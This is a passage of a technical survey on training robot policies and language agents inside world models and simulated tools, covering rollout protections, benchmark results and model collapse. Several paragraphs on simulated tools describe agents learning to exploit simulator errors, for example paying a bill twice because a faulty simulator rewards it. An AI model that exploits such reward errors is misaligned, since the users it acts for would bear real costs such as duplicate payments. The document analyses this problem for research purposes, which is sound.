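World models often mispredict the results of untried actions, yet policies trained with them can still improve. So a generator's data may help even when it is inaccurate, provided the errors do little damage. Developers limit the damage by keeping generated clips short, starting them from real situations, discarding suspicious ones and correcting the generator with new recordings. These protections have worked fairly well on robots, but only new recordings can correct an error that the generator makes every time.

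### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu, Zhang and Levine, 2019) introduced an influential early protection called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). An agent collects real experience and trains a world model on it. The agent then starts from states it visited in the real environment and runs its current policy inside the model for only k steps from each, producing many short generated branches off the real trajectories. *XPACE* (Wei, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as balancing additional experience against model error.

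Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the branches can mislead the agent. In simplified form, the policy's value V in the real environment and its value Vₖ on the branched data satisfy

V ≥ Vₖ − (2 r_max / (1 − γ)) · [γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m].

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor. ε_π measures how much the current policy's actions differ from those of the policy that collected the real data, and ε_m measures the model's error at each step. Both ε terms range from 0 to 1.

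With no branches (k = 0), the agent learns only from real data, which are accurate but out of date because an older policy collected them. Lengthening the branches from k to k + 1 steps subtracts γᵏ ε_π from the bracket and adds ε_m, so the extra step is worthwhile as long as ε_m is smaller than γᵏ ε_π. Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε_π is 10%. The best length is then 69 steps if the model's error is 5% per step, 11 steps if it is 9%, and zero if it is 10% or more. By this measure, a generator doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, as long as its error per step is smaller than ε_π, which measures how out of date the real data are.

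ε_m can't be measured from old recordings because it is the error on the current policy's actions. MBPO therefore collects new real experience throughout training and retrains the model on it.

Short branches can harm learning even with fresh data. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tests MBPO and related methods on two standard collections of simulated robot tasks. The methods did well on OpenAI Gym, but adding generated rollouts made learning worse on most tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. Success on one set of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee success on another, even when the tasks are similar and use the same physics engine.

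### WoVR's three protections

MBPO's world models predicted a few numbers, such as joint angles. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) applies similar ideas to video. It starts with a robot policy trained on demonstrations and improves it inside a 5-billion-parameter video model. The policy makes a group of imagined attempts from the same starting point, a small classifier judges from the generated images which ones succeeded, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If the video model shows a success that wouldn't really happen, the policy learns actions that would fail on a real robot.

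The first protection is to anchor every rollout to a real image. The model generates video in chunks, each based on the last few frames it generated, so a cup that shifts slightly in one chunk may have vanished several chunks later. Jiang and colleagues therefore give the model the real first frame along with these recent frames for every chunk. During training, they add a little noise to the recent frames but not to the first one, so that the model learns to tolerate errors in its own frames. In rollouts of 512 frames, a standard measure of image error rose from 36.7 to 73.9 without the first frame and to 44.7 without the noise. They didn't measure how much either change affected the policy.

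Anchoring can also cause errors. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, found that in unfamiliar scenes their model copied objects from the first frame into later ones where they no longer belonged. They reduced the problem by gradually adding noise to the first frame as the rollout went on.

WoVR's second protection is to start some rollouts near the moment that decides whether the task succeeds. A rollout from the beginning has to simulate the robot's whole approach correctly before the gripper touches the object. For the later starts, Jiang and colleagues estimate when the original policy tends to fail at each task and use real frames recorded just before then. Like MBPO's branches, these rollouts begin in a real state and leave less time for errors.

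The third protection is to refresh the world model. As the policy improves, it tries actions that are rare in the model's training data. Jiang and colleagues saw the imagined success rate keep rising while the real one lagged behind. They then ran the improved policy in the real environment, trained the world model further on the results and resumed training the policy. Afterward, the two success rates were closer.

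They compared WoVR with an earlier method, *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026). WMPO also trains its world model on the policy's own rollouts, including failures. But it generates every attempt from start to finish, because it is hard to tell from a short clip whether a task will succeed. Zhu and colleagues report that their policies learned to correct mistakes in ways that none of the demonstrations show.

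The table shows success rates on LIBERO, where a physics simulator stands in for the real environment. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, and every method except imitation could use 2,500 simulator trajectories per suite. Online training used them directly, while WMPO and WoVR used them to train world models. WoVR used 1,500 for its first world model and 1,000 for the refresh.

| Method | Average, starting from one demonstration per task (%) | Long tasks only, same start (%) | Average, starting from all demonstrations (%) |
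|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 13.8 | 88.1 |
| Online training | 44.6 | 14.6 | 89.7 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 | 92.4 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 | 96.0 |

On the long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up, WMPO made no progress, while WoVR more than doubled the success rate.

Jiang and colleagues removed the protections one at a time on two of the suites. The original policy succeeded 50.0% of the time on these, and the full method 82.5%. Without the starts near critical moments, the rate was 79.7%. Without the refresh, it was 75.8% when the world model had only the first 1,500 trajectories, and 77.5% when it had 1,000 more from the original policy. So an extra 1,000 trajectories raised the success rate by 6.7 points if they came from the improved policy, but by only 1.7 if they came from the original one.

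But most of the improvement came without any refresh. With the same number of trajectories and no refresh, WoVR scored about 11 points higher than WMPO, which averaged 66.6% on the same two suites. WoVR's larger and steadier video model probably accounts for much of that difference, so accuracy still matters a good deal.

On a real Franka arm, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, while WMPO reached 64.5%. On an AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, WoVR raised it from 15.5% to 28.9% on three other tasks, while WMPO reached 18.9%. Each task had 30 trials. Jiang and colleagues skipped the refresh in these tests to save effort. They trained each world model once, on 120 to 210 real rollouts per task from several saved versions of the original policy that behaved differently. Varied recordings may therefore provide some of the refresh's benefit. But Jiang and colleagues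 didn't compare these results with online training on the real robots or with training the policy simply to imitate the successful rollouts.

### Recoveries from mistakes no one made

In DAgger, described earlier, an expert corrects the learner's real mistakes. *WM-DAgger* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates both the mistakes and the corrections.

They choose a random moment in a real demonstration and invent a detour from it. The robot's hand moves in a straight line away from its position p for k steps, then retraces the line. *XPACE*, which uses the same construction, writes the hand's position at step j as

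p + μ d(j) v, where d(j) = j for the first k steps and 2k − j for the next k.

Here v is the direction of the detour and μ is the length of a step. In WM-DAgger, a world model generates what a camera on the hand would see during the detour. The policy trains only on the return half, so it learns to recover without learning to stray. The corrective actions are the outward steps in reverse, so no expert is needed.

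If a detour moves the robot's hand towards the goal, the return moves it away, and the policy learns to retreat. Yu and colleagues therefore allow only detours at least 120° away from the demonstrator's next movement, so that the return is within 60° of it. When they dropped this rule, the robot moved erratically and never succeeded. The accuracy of the world model had little to do with this failure, because the policy would have learned the wrong actions even from perfect video.

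The detour also provides a way to detect bad video. The hand ends where it started, so the last generated image should match the real starting image. The last image is the most likely to be wrong, because errors accumulate. Yu and colleagues use an image-recognition network to compare the two images and discard clips with below-average similarity.

This check makes clever use of a recording the developers already have, but it can reject accurate clips. Suppose the detour would have knocked over a bottle. An accurate clip ends with the bottle lying down and probably fails the check, whereas a clip in which the hand passes through the bottle and leaves it standing may pass. The filter is therefore more reliable at detecting drifting hands than at judging disturbed objects. Because its threshold is the average, it also rejects roughly half the clips, however good or bad the batch is.

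Yu and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to push a soft bag into a basket. They ran 30 trials for each policy and used 1,500 generated recoveries by default.

| Real demonstrations | Imitation only (%) | With generated recoveries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 93.3 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 96.7 |

With 20 demonstrations and 300 recoveries, success was 46.7%, and doubling the recoveries from 1,500 to 3,000 brought no gain. Removing the filter lowered success to 66.7% according to the paper's table, or 46.7% according to its text. The method also helped on harder tasks, raising success from 13.3% to 73.3% at putting a ballot paper through a slot and from 0% to 46.7% at folding a towel.

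The world model also had five minutes of extra real data per task, in which a person moved the gripper around and handled objects at random. Without this data, the success rate at pushing the bag was 83.3%, still far above imitation alone. WM-DAgger never needed recordings of the trained policy, but Yu and colleagues didn't compare it with ordinary DAgger, so it is unclear how many generated recoveries would match one real correction.

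Wei and colleagues tried the idea on a humanoid robot, with generated recoveries making up only 8% of the training mixture. Each detour lasts 16 or 32 frames before the real demonstration resumes, so drift in the world model can't spoil the rest of the task. Average success over three tasks rose from 61.7% to 86.7%, and success at pouring water rose from 50% to 95%. However, the improved policy also had more training than the original, and Wei and colleagues didn't give another copy the same extra training without the recoveries. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra training.

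### Adding generated data or replacing real data

*WorldSample* limits generated data to 30% of each training batch while the robot continues to practice in the real world, with a person stepping in when necessary. The share is smaller when the policy's choice of action is uncertain. The method also balances generated successes against generated failures, so that the successes don't inflate the policy's estimates of how well its actions will turn out.

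Over five tasks on a real robot arm, average success was 82% with generated data and 56% for similar training without it. Training took 64 minutes on average instead of 83. WMPO, which trained the policy only on imagined attempts in the same world model, reached 69%. These results are good evidence that generated data can help even when real practice continues, and that real practice helps too.

The evidence for the individual limits is less clear. Success at inserting a block into a hole fell from 95% to 61% without the schedule for generated data and to 76% without the balancing. Without either, it fell only to 86%, but that policy trained for more than three times as many steps as the full method. Fresh data made a much clearer difference to the world model. Training it on rollouts from the robot's practice, instead of on demonstrations, cut its squared image error roughly 65-fold.

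*DexTouch-WM*, the study that replaced half of 200 real robot-hand trajectories with generated ones, reports a less favorable result. It used two versions of the world model, one adapted to the tasks with only robot data and the other with half robot and half human data. The scores below are averages over four tasks on the real robot, where 1 means completing every task.

| Policy | All real | Half generated, robot-data model | Half generated, mixed-data model |
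|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| π0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

The half-generated data did worse in five of six cases. With ten trials per task, a gap as small as 0.694 versus 0.731 could easily be chance, but the larger drops are harder to attribute to chance. The generator's task was also fairly easy, since it didn't have to invent any actions.

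These results don't contradict WorldSample's, because *DexTouch-WM* replaced real data instead of adding to it. They suggest that a generated trajectory is usually less useful than a real one. The study didn't train a policy on the 100 real trajectories alone, so it can't show whether the generated ones helped at all. The experiment also didn't save any robot time, since each generated trajectory was based on an existing recording.

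### Which protections need fresh real data

Developers can anchor rollouts, keep them short, filter them and cap their share of the training data without recording anything new. Starting rollouts near critical moments requires real recordings of the policy's attempts, but one batch may be enough. A refresh requires new recordings whenever the policy has changed substantially.

Wang and colleagues add another protection that needs no recordings. When a vision-language model judges an imagined attempt successful, the world model simulates the same actions again from different random noise. If the second version fails, they discard the attempt. With a world model that was not trained on the test tasks, this raised the average success rate on LIBERO from 49.4% to 52.3%.

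The check catches errors that vary from one generation to the next, but not consistent ones. If the model always shows a cup surviving a squeeze that would crack a real one, both versions succeed and the policy learns to squeeze that hard. Squeezing a real cup would expose the error, but developers can't stage a tornado each time they change a driving policy. For the rare events they most want to generate, they may have only protections that miss consistent errors.

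Developers who can collect real data must also decide whether to use it to train a world model or to train the policy directly. Wang and colleagues come closest to answering this question. All the policies in the table started from the same training, which included one demonstration of each test task. The trajectory counts are per suite of ten LIBERO tasks.

| Further training | Trajectories from the test tasks | Average success (%) |
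|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 43.4 |
| Online | 522 | 47.9 |
| Online | 2,570 | 58.8 |
| In a world model pretrained on other tasks | 10 | 52.3 |
| In the same model, after adding the 10 demonstrations | 10 | 57.1 |
| In the same model, after adding 500 rollouts | 510 | 66.0 |
| In WoVR's world model | 2,510 | 60.9 |

With about 500 trajectories, the pretrained world model beat online training by 18 points, even though online training used the simulator's actual result for each attempt and the world model relied on a vision-language model's estimate. But the pretrained model had also learned from rollouts on 90 other LIBERO tasks, which aren't included in the trajectory counts. WoVR's world model had no such pretraining, and with about 2,500 trajectories it beat online training by only 2 points.

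In WoVR's own tests, the gap was 25 points, partly because 2,500 trajectories of online training gained only 4 points, compared with 15 in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The two teams also used different starting policies and rewards. The advantage of a world model evidently depends a lot on how well the competing method works.

The accuracy of the video mattered here as well. Each addition to the pretrained model's data made its video more accurate, and average success rose each time. On the suite with unfamiliar objects, where the video was worst before those additions, training in the model raised success by less than one point, even with the check for false successes.

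A decisive experiment would give every method the same number of hours with a real robot and its operator, counting demonstrations, random play, failed attempts and time spent resetting objects. Some policies would use all of those hours for more demonstrations, human corrections or well-tuned online training. Others would train in a world model that was either built once at the start or refreshed later using half of the hours. Researchers would repeat the experiment with different numbers of hours and include tasks with breakage or spills, where anchoring and filtering are least likely to help.

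If the world model built once performed best at every amount of real data, the optimists would be right that a generator's errors are mostly manageable. If only the refreshed model performed best, generated data would help developers get more out of real data but wouldn't replace it. If the methods without generated data caught up as the hours of real data increased, generated data would help only developers who can't collect much real data.

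## Language agents trained on simulated tools and websites

A language model can simulate the software that an agent uses to book flights or repair databases, because that software mostly returns text. A robot's world model, by contrast, has to predict friction and breakage from pictures. Agents trained on simulated software do well on tests that run real code, even though the simulators often predict the consequences of an action incorrectly.

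Developers want simulated software for agents to practice on because many real websites can't be reset after each attempt, and some actions, such as deleting an item, are irreversible. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents on WebArena, a set of working websites built for testing, but could run only four sessions at a time.

### How the loop works and how it can go wrong

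The agent issues a tool call, which is a command with arguments, such as "cancel booking 7". A second language model, the simulator, reads the tool descriptions and the conversation so far and writes what the tool would have returned. The agent reads this result and makes its next call. When the agent finishes, the simulator or another model judges whether the agent completed the task and assigns a reward, usually 1 or 0. Training makes the calls in successful attempts more likely. Some developers skip the reward and train a model to copy generated sequences of calls and results.

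A real booking system permanently updates its database when a booking is cancelled. A simulator that only generates text has to infer the current state from the conversation, and it can get that state wrong.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $200 electricity bill. The agent looks up the bill, pays it and looks it up again to confirm, but the simulator has not kept a record of the payment and reports the bill as unpaid. The agent pays again, the simulator now reports the bill as paid, and the judge gives a reward of 1. Attempts that stop after one payment seem to fail, so training makes double payments more likely, and with a real bank the user would pay $400.

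### Simia: many trajectories from a few recordings

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) present a method called Simia. They gave GPT-5 or o4-mini a description of the available tools, the rules the agent must follow and one recorded trajectory as an example. The model wrote an entire new trajectory in one go, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' replies. Simple rules checked that each call was readable and named an available tool, but nothing checked whether the replies were correct.

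The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model trained by imitation. τ²-Bench tests customer service for a fictional airline and shop, OfficeBench tests using office software, and AgentBench tests shopping, browsing the web and running computer commands. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Recorded trajectories | Simulated trajectories | Score before training | Score after training on recorded | Score after training on simulated |
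|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | about 5,000 | 90,000 | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 |
| OfficeBench | 76 | 30,000 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 |
| AgentBench | 668 | 15,000 | 31.2 | 36.4 | 41.6 |

The method is meant to produce more training data, and the simulated sets are much larger than the recorded ones. With equal numbers of trajectories, training on simulated ones worked about as well as training on recorded ones on OfficeBench and AgentBench, and better on τ²-Bench. But GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the agent's decisions as well as the tool replies, and both are far better at these tasks than the model being trained, so the improvement may come from copying a stronger agent, regardless of how accurate the tool replies were.

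Simia did not use the test systems but drew on good information about them. For τ²-Bench, the recordings came from an airline and a shop that closely match the ones in the test. These results show that a simulator can add variety to examples from a familiar system, but not that it can predict how an unfamiliar one behaves.

Li and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B practice on OfficeBench tasks that involve one application, then tested it on tasks that involve two or three. Before practice, it scored 57.8% on the two-application tasks and 27.3% on the three-application tasks. Practice with the real software raised these scores to 60.8% and 28.6%, while practice with a simulator raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%. The percentages look like fractions of about 50 tasks, so the simulator's lead over the real software is only two or three tasks on each test.

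This lead came from the difference in error messages. The real software returned the same short message whatever the agent had done wrong. The simulator's messages described the specific problem, such as a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct it. An agent can therefore learn more from a simulator than from the software it imitates, as long as the rules the simulator describes are real.

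### DreamGym: practice with retrieved examples

Chen and colleagues trained a simulator for their system, DreamGym. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and trained it on recorded trajectories to which a stronger model had added an explanation of each step. For every new action, the simulator receives the task, the conversation so far and the most similar steps from a store of past trajectories. It reasons about what should happen, then writes the next page as a short list of buttons, links and text.

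The store starts with real recordings and grows as the simulator adds its own output, so an early mistake could lead to later ones. Retrieval still seems to help. Success on WebShop, an online shopping test, fell from 63.9% to 59.2% without retrieval and to 55.8% without the reasoning.

The simulator also generates new tasks, based on those where the agent's results vary most. If the agent succeeds on a share q of its attempts, the variance is q(1 − q), which is highest when it succeeds half the time. This is a sensible way to find tasks of the right difficulty. But results can also vary because the simulator responds inconsistently, and the method would then produce more tasks with that problem.

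The table shows success rates averaged across three small learners. All practice used the same training algorithm, and a different algorithm gave a similar pattern. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text.

| Training | Real steps used by the agent | WebShop (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| Practice in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
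| Practice in the simulator | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| Simulator first, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

The zero in the table does not count the recordings used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues used 3,600 trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps each, these contain 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment, roughly half as many as training in the real environment used. Fewer may be enough, since agents trained in a simulator built from 10,000 steps still succeeded more than half the time on WebShop.

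Simulated practice matched real practice on WebShop, but on ALFWorld it did worse than real practice and no better than copying. The simulator may have lost track of objects in ALFWorld, which stay where the agent puts them and remain clean or hot for later steps, but the experiments don't test this.

DreamGym's WebArena result is weaker than it first appears. The paper's text puts the success rate above 30%, but its results table gives 9.1% to 14.5%. The average of 11.7% is about 19 of the 165 test tasks, compared with 11 tasks after real practice. Real practice was also at a disadvantage, because some sessions failed to run properly and WebArena's scoring misjudged some tasks. The result is good evidence that simulators are convenient, but little evidence of whether they are accurate.

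Combining simulated and real practice gave the best results. Simulated practice followed by 5,000 real steps beat 80,000 real steps on average in all three environments, which suggests that a simulator is most useful as preparation for training in the real environment.

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, on far more real data, with over 10 million trajectories covering seven kinds of software, according to the announcement reproduced in IT之家's *阿里千问发布首个原生语言世界模型Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The team reports that agents that practiced in a simulation whose conditions it controlled did better on three tests than agents that practiced in an uncontrolled simulation or in real environments. But the researchers call real interaction the gold standard for making agents reliable, according to 智东西's *开源！阿里甩出首个语言世界模型，能造智能体环境* (2026).

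### How accurate the simulators are

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured simulators directly. They started with tools written as ordinary programs, ran them and recorded the stored data before and after each call. They then gave language models the data before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the stored data. If s is the data before the call and Δ̂ is the predicted list of changes, the predicted result is

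ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂).

The prediction counts as correct only if ŝ′ is identical to the data the program produced. The reply is scored separately, also by exact match.

The table gives results for seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 100 calls in each row.

| Changes made by the call | Stored data exactly right, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
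| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

The models nearly always recognized when a call changes nothing, but they did badly when a call changes several things. Accuracy partly recovered on calls that make seven changes, probably because these calls repeat one simple change, such as blocking out a week of dates in a calendar. For calls that change something in the main benchmark of 400 calls, letting the models reason first raised their accuracy from 10–23% to 19–25%.

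Many of the errors don't show up in the reply the agent receives. On main-benchmark calls that make five changes to the stored data, a model called GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply 90% of the time but got the stored data right only 2% of the time. In the electricity example, the simulator would correctly confirm the payment but fail to update the bill, and the agent would see the error only when it looked up the bill again.

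Models also applied rules that did not exist. In one test, the agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and three of the models rejected them on the grounds that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. Another rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. An agent that practiced with these simulators could learn to avoid actions that would have worked.

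The exact-match rule exaggerates the problem. Some programs store the time of the call, which no model can know without running the code. One model identified all five changes made by a login check but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. Such values appear in about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes. But even if all of those failures counted as correct, GPT-5.4 would get only about 42% of these calls right. Newer models may do better.

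Training a model specifically for this job also helps a little. Liu and colleagues' model, which has 4 billion parameters, got 45.3% of the main benchmark right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven general models. It still got only 2% right on calls with five changes.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the success of Simia and DreamGym. Chen and colleagues argue that agents need consistent consequences and correct rewards, not perfect realism, and they prove a guarantee using a version of the simulation lemma described earlier. The guarantee is too weak to explain the results, because with an effective horizon of ten steps, an error of 3% per step would cancel the largest possible gain, and the simulators in *EnvSimBench* err far more often.

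A better explanation is that most errors in stored data don't affect what the agent should do next. An agent that rebooks a flight needs to learn to check the fare rules before it changes the ticket, and it can learn this even if the simulator invents the passenger's address or fails to record the time of the change. The errors do the most harm when a later step depends on an earlier change, as in the electricity example. Training for reward increases the harm because agents learn to exploit the errors.

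### Remembering earlier results

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, give the simulator a memory. In their system, an agent attempts each task 16 times, and training compares the attempts. If the same call gets different replies in different attempts, one attempt may succeed by luck and the agent learns from noise. They therefore keep a list for each task,

M = {(uᵢ, yᵢ)}, with uᵢ = (toolᵢ, argumentsᵢ),

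where yᵢ is the reply to call uᵢ. When the agent makes a call, the simulator looks for an equivalent one in the list and repeats the earlier reply. If there isn't one, it writes a new reply and adds it. The lists average about 30 entries, so the whole list fits in the simulator's prompt.

This works well for facts that don't change, such as the price of a flight, but it doesn't solve the problem in the electricity example and could even cause it. The agent's first lookup puts "unpaid" in the list. When the agent makes the same lookup after paying, the rule requires the simulator to repeat "unpaid". A capable simulator might account for the payment and return "paid" despite the rule. But because all 16 attempts share the list, the simulator could then repeat "paid" in another attempt where the agent hasn't paid yet.

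The list would need to include the system's state along with the tool and its arguments. Lyu and colleagues did not train an agent without the memory, so it isn't clear how much the memory helped.

### Writing the environment as code

Another solution is to have a language model write a program once, and have that program respond to the agent's actions. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Microsoft Research. A coding agent invents a person and plans what that person does over several days. It then builds the contents of the person's computer by adding each day's work to what is already there. A second coding agent checks the result against the plan and asks for corrections. The collection has 640 computer states, which agents can use through a screen, typed commands or tool calls. Each task comes with a verifier that determines whether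 the agent completed it.

A program handles the electricity example correctly because the payment changes a stored value, so the second lookup returns "paid" no matter how many steps come in between. A verifier can also confirm that the agent paid exactly once, and developers can read and test the program's code. An agent's mistakes do no damage outside the program. *Agent World Model in the Wild* cites the security risk of practicing on real systems as one reason for the approach.

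But a program can be consistent and still behave differently from the real system. Suppose the program marks a bill as paid immediately, while the real bank leaves it unpaid until the payment clears two days later. An agent trained with the program could learn to pay again whenever a bill still appears unpaid after a payment. This does no harm in the program, where that never happens, but it leads to double payments at the real bank. The verifier can't catch the mistake if it also assumes that payments clear immediately.

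*EnvSimBench* has a related limit, because its correct answers come from automatically written programs. In one test, four models changed the status of some returned equipment to the same sensible value, which was not in the code. The benchmark rightly counts this as an error, since the models were given the code, but real equipment software might well use the value they chose. The benchmark measures how faithfully a model follows a given program, not how well the model or the program matches software that people use.

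### Which skills carry over

Lyu and colleagues provide the best evidence on this question because they used no recordings of the systems in their tests. A language model generated 15,096 tasks and a separate set of tools for each one. The tasks leave out important details, which the agent has to get by asking a simulated user. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average score across the airline, telephone and shop parts of τ²-Bench. All three kinds of training included about 4,000 mathematics and search problems.

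| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8 |
| Mathematics and search only | 28.8 |
| With simulated tools, all details given at the start | 28.7 |
| With simulated tools, agent must ask for details | 43.3 |

Practice with simulated tools helped only when the agent had to ask questions. This suggests that the agent learned how to conduct a conversation and find missing information, but little about how tools behave. In a smaller experiment, replacing the simulator with a model about eight times larger did not improve the agent, which also suggests that the accuracy of the tool replies wasn't the main limit.

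DreamGym's results fit this explanation. Agents that practiced on the simulated shop did better on WebArena than agents that had copied recordings from WebArena itself, and the same held with the shop and WebArena swapped. Neither kind of practice carried over well to household tasks such as heating an egg. Searching, reading a page and choosing the next link are useful on almost any website, but they don't help with those tasks.

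General procedures, including asking before acting, choosing a suitable tool and following a written policy, therefore seem to transfer well. There is much less reason to trust what an agent learns about side effects, unusual errors and delays. The tests cover some side effects, since τ²-Bench compares the final database with the correct one, but they run on small, well-documented systems, where the simulator can usually infer the rules from the tool descriptions.

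A useful experiment would be to take a program with a real database, deliberately make it lose 1%, 5% or 20% of an agent's changes, and train a separate agent at each level. Testing the agents on the undamaged program would show how many changes can be lost during training before performance suffers, and whether agents start to repeat payments and bookings.

A second experiment would compare simulators with the safe test version of software that companies use. Some agents would practice with a language-model simulator, some with a program written by a model, and some with the test version, all for the same number of attempts. The simulator and the program would rely on the same documents and recordings. Researchers would test every agent on the software itself and score tasks that depend on earlier changes separately from tasks that depend on undocumented behavior. They would also count duplicate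 and unnecessary actions, which a simple success rate can leave out.

If agents trained in the language-model simulator did as well as the others on every kind of task, the optimists would be right about software. If they did worse only on tasks where earlier changes matter, developers could use simulators to teach procedures and programs to teach the rest. If both groups did worse on undocumented behavior, the sceptics would be right that agents can learn it only from the real system.

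## Model collapse and repeated training on generated data

Many of the projects described so far, including DreamGen, used their generator once. If developers repeatedly used the trained robot's behavior as data for the next generator, each model would inherit the errors and omissions of the last. This can lead to model collapse. Compounding error is a separate problem that grows within a single rollout. Developers can largely avoid collapse by keeping their real data and adding more. That protects behavior in the real data, but the result for undemonstrated behavior depends mostly on the first generator and the checker.

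### How refitting loses variety

Suppose 100 recordings show how wide a robot opens its gripper before it grasps a cup, and the widths follow a bell curve. A model estimates the mean and variance of the widths and generates 100 new ones. The next model does the same using only the generated widths.

A sample varies slightly less around its own mean than around the true mean, so the variance estimated from n samples is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, and after 100 rounds 37% of the original variance is left (0.99¹⁰⁰).

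Statisticians can correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, because the errors multiply. If a number is equally likely to rise by half or fall by half each round, its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave only 75% of it. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. The mean also drifts at random, since there are no real data to correct it.

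Rare values disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, the share of widths more than three original standard deviations from the mean drops from about one in 370 to one in 1.4 million. The share within one original standard deviation rises from 68% to 90%. An average score could easily fail to show this change.

Distinct kinds of behavior disappear in a similar way. Suppose a robot catches a slipping cup in 1% of generated trajectories. A batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no catches, and a model that learns only from that batch won't generate any. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each model copies the proportions in its data exactly, a behavior with probability q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. The catch therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the robot's only behavior.

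### Replacing the data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on generated data with OPT-125m, a small language model. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then used it to generate a dataset of the same size for training the next model, and repeated the cycle. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The models generated text with a method that favors likely wording, which probably reduced variety by itself. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

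The main experiment therefore assumes that developers throw away their real data, which they have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when they keep everything. In a linear regression model, they compared the test error after n rounds with the error after the first. If each round's data replace the last, the error is n times as large. If the data accumulate, it is

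1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Round i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

In the table's third option, the newest model generates an entirely new dataset each round, as large as the accumulated one would be. All figures are multiples of the first round's error.

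| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger generated sets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More generated data slow the growth in error, but in this model only keeping the old data stops it.

Experiments with neural networks mostly gave the same result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories, and prediction error rose over the rounds when newly generated stories replaced the earlier data but not when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the test shows the value of keeping the original dataset, whether people or models wrote it. The pattern was similar for models of molecules over eight rounds. With models of faces, error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when it was replaced, and the generated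 faces apparently lost details such as glasses and accessories.

### Why a small share can stop progress

Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but developers want the error to fall as they add data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, show that even if only 1% of the data is generated, adding more can stop reducing the error after a certain point.

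They also study linear regression, but with one mixture of real and generated data and no repeated rounds. The generated data follow a slightly wrong rule, and the error in that rule doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. If a share p of the data is generated, a model that treats all the data alike ends up a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the wrong one. With unlimited data, its squared error levels off at about

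p² · D,

where D is the squared error from training only on generated data. Without generated data, it would keep falling towards zero.

The result is less alarming than it sounds if the share of generated data is small. At 1%, the error levels off at a ten-thousandth of D, so a developer might never have enough data to notice. At 50%, it levels off at a quarter of D, which would matter with much less data. The theory also predicts that poor generated data usually harm larger models more, although this can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its dataset.

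This result doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the two papers assume different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' generator starts with random errors from a finite sample, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume a consistent error. A video model that always shows a cup surviving a hard squeeze makes a consistent error, and training on more of its videos won't correct it.

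### Eight definitions of collapse

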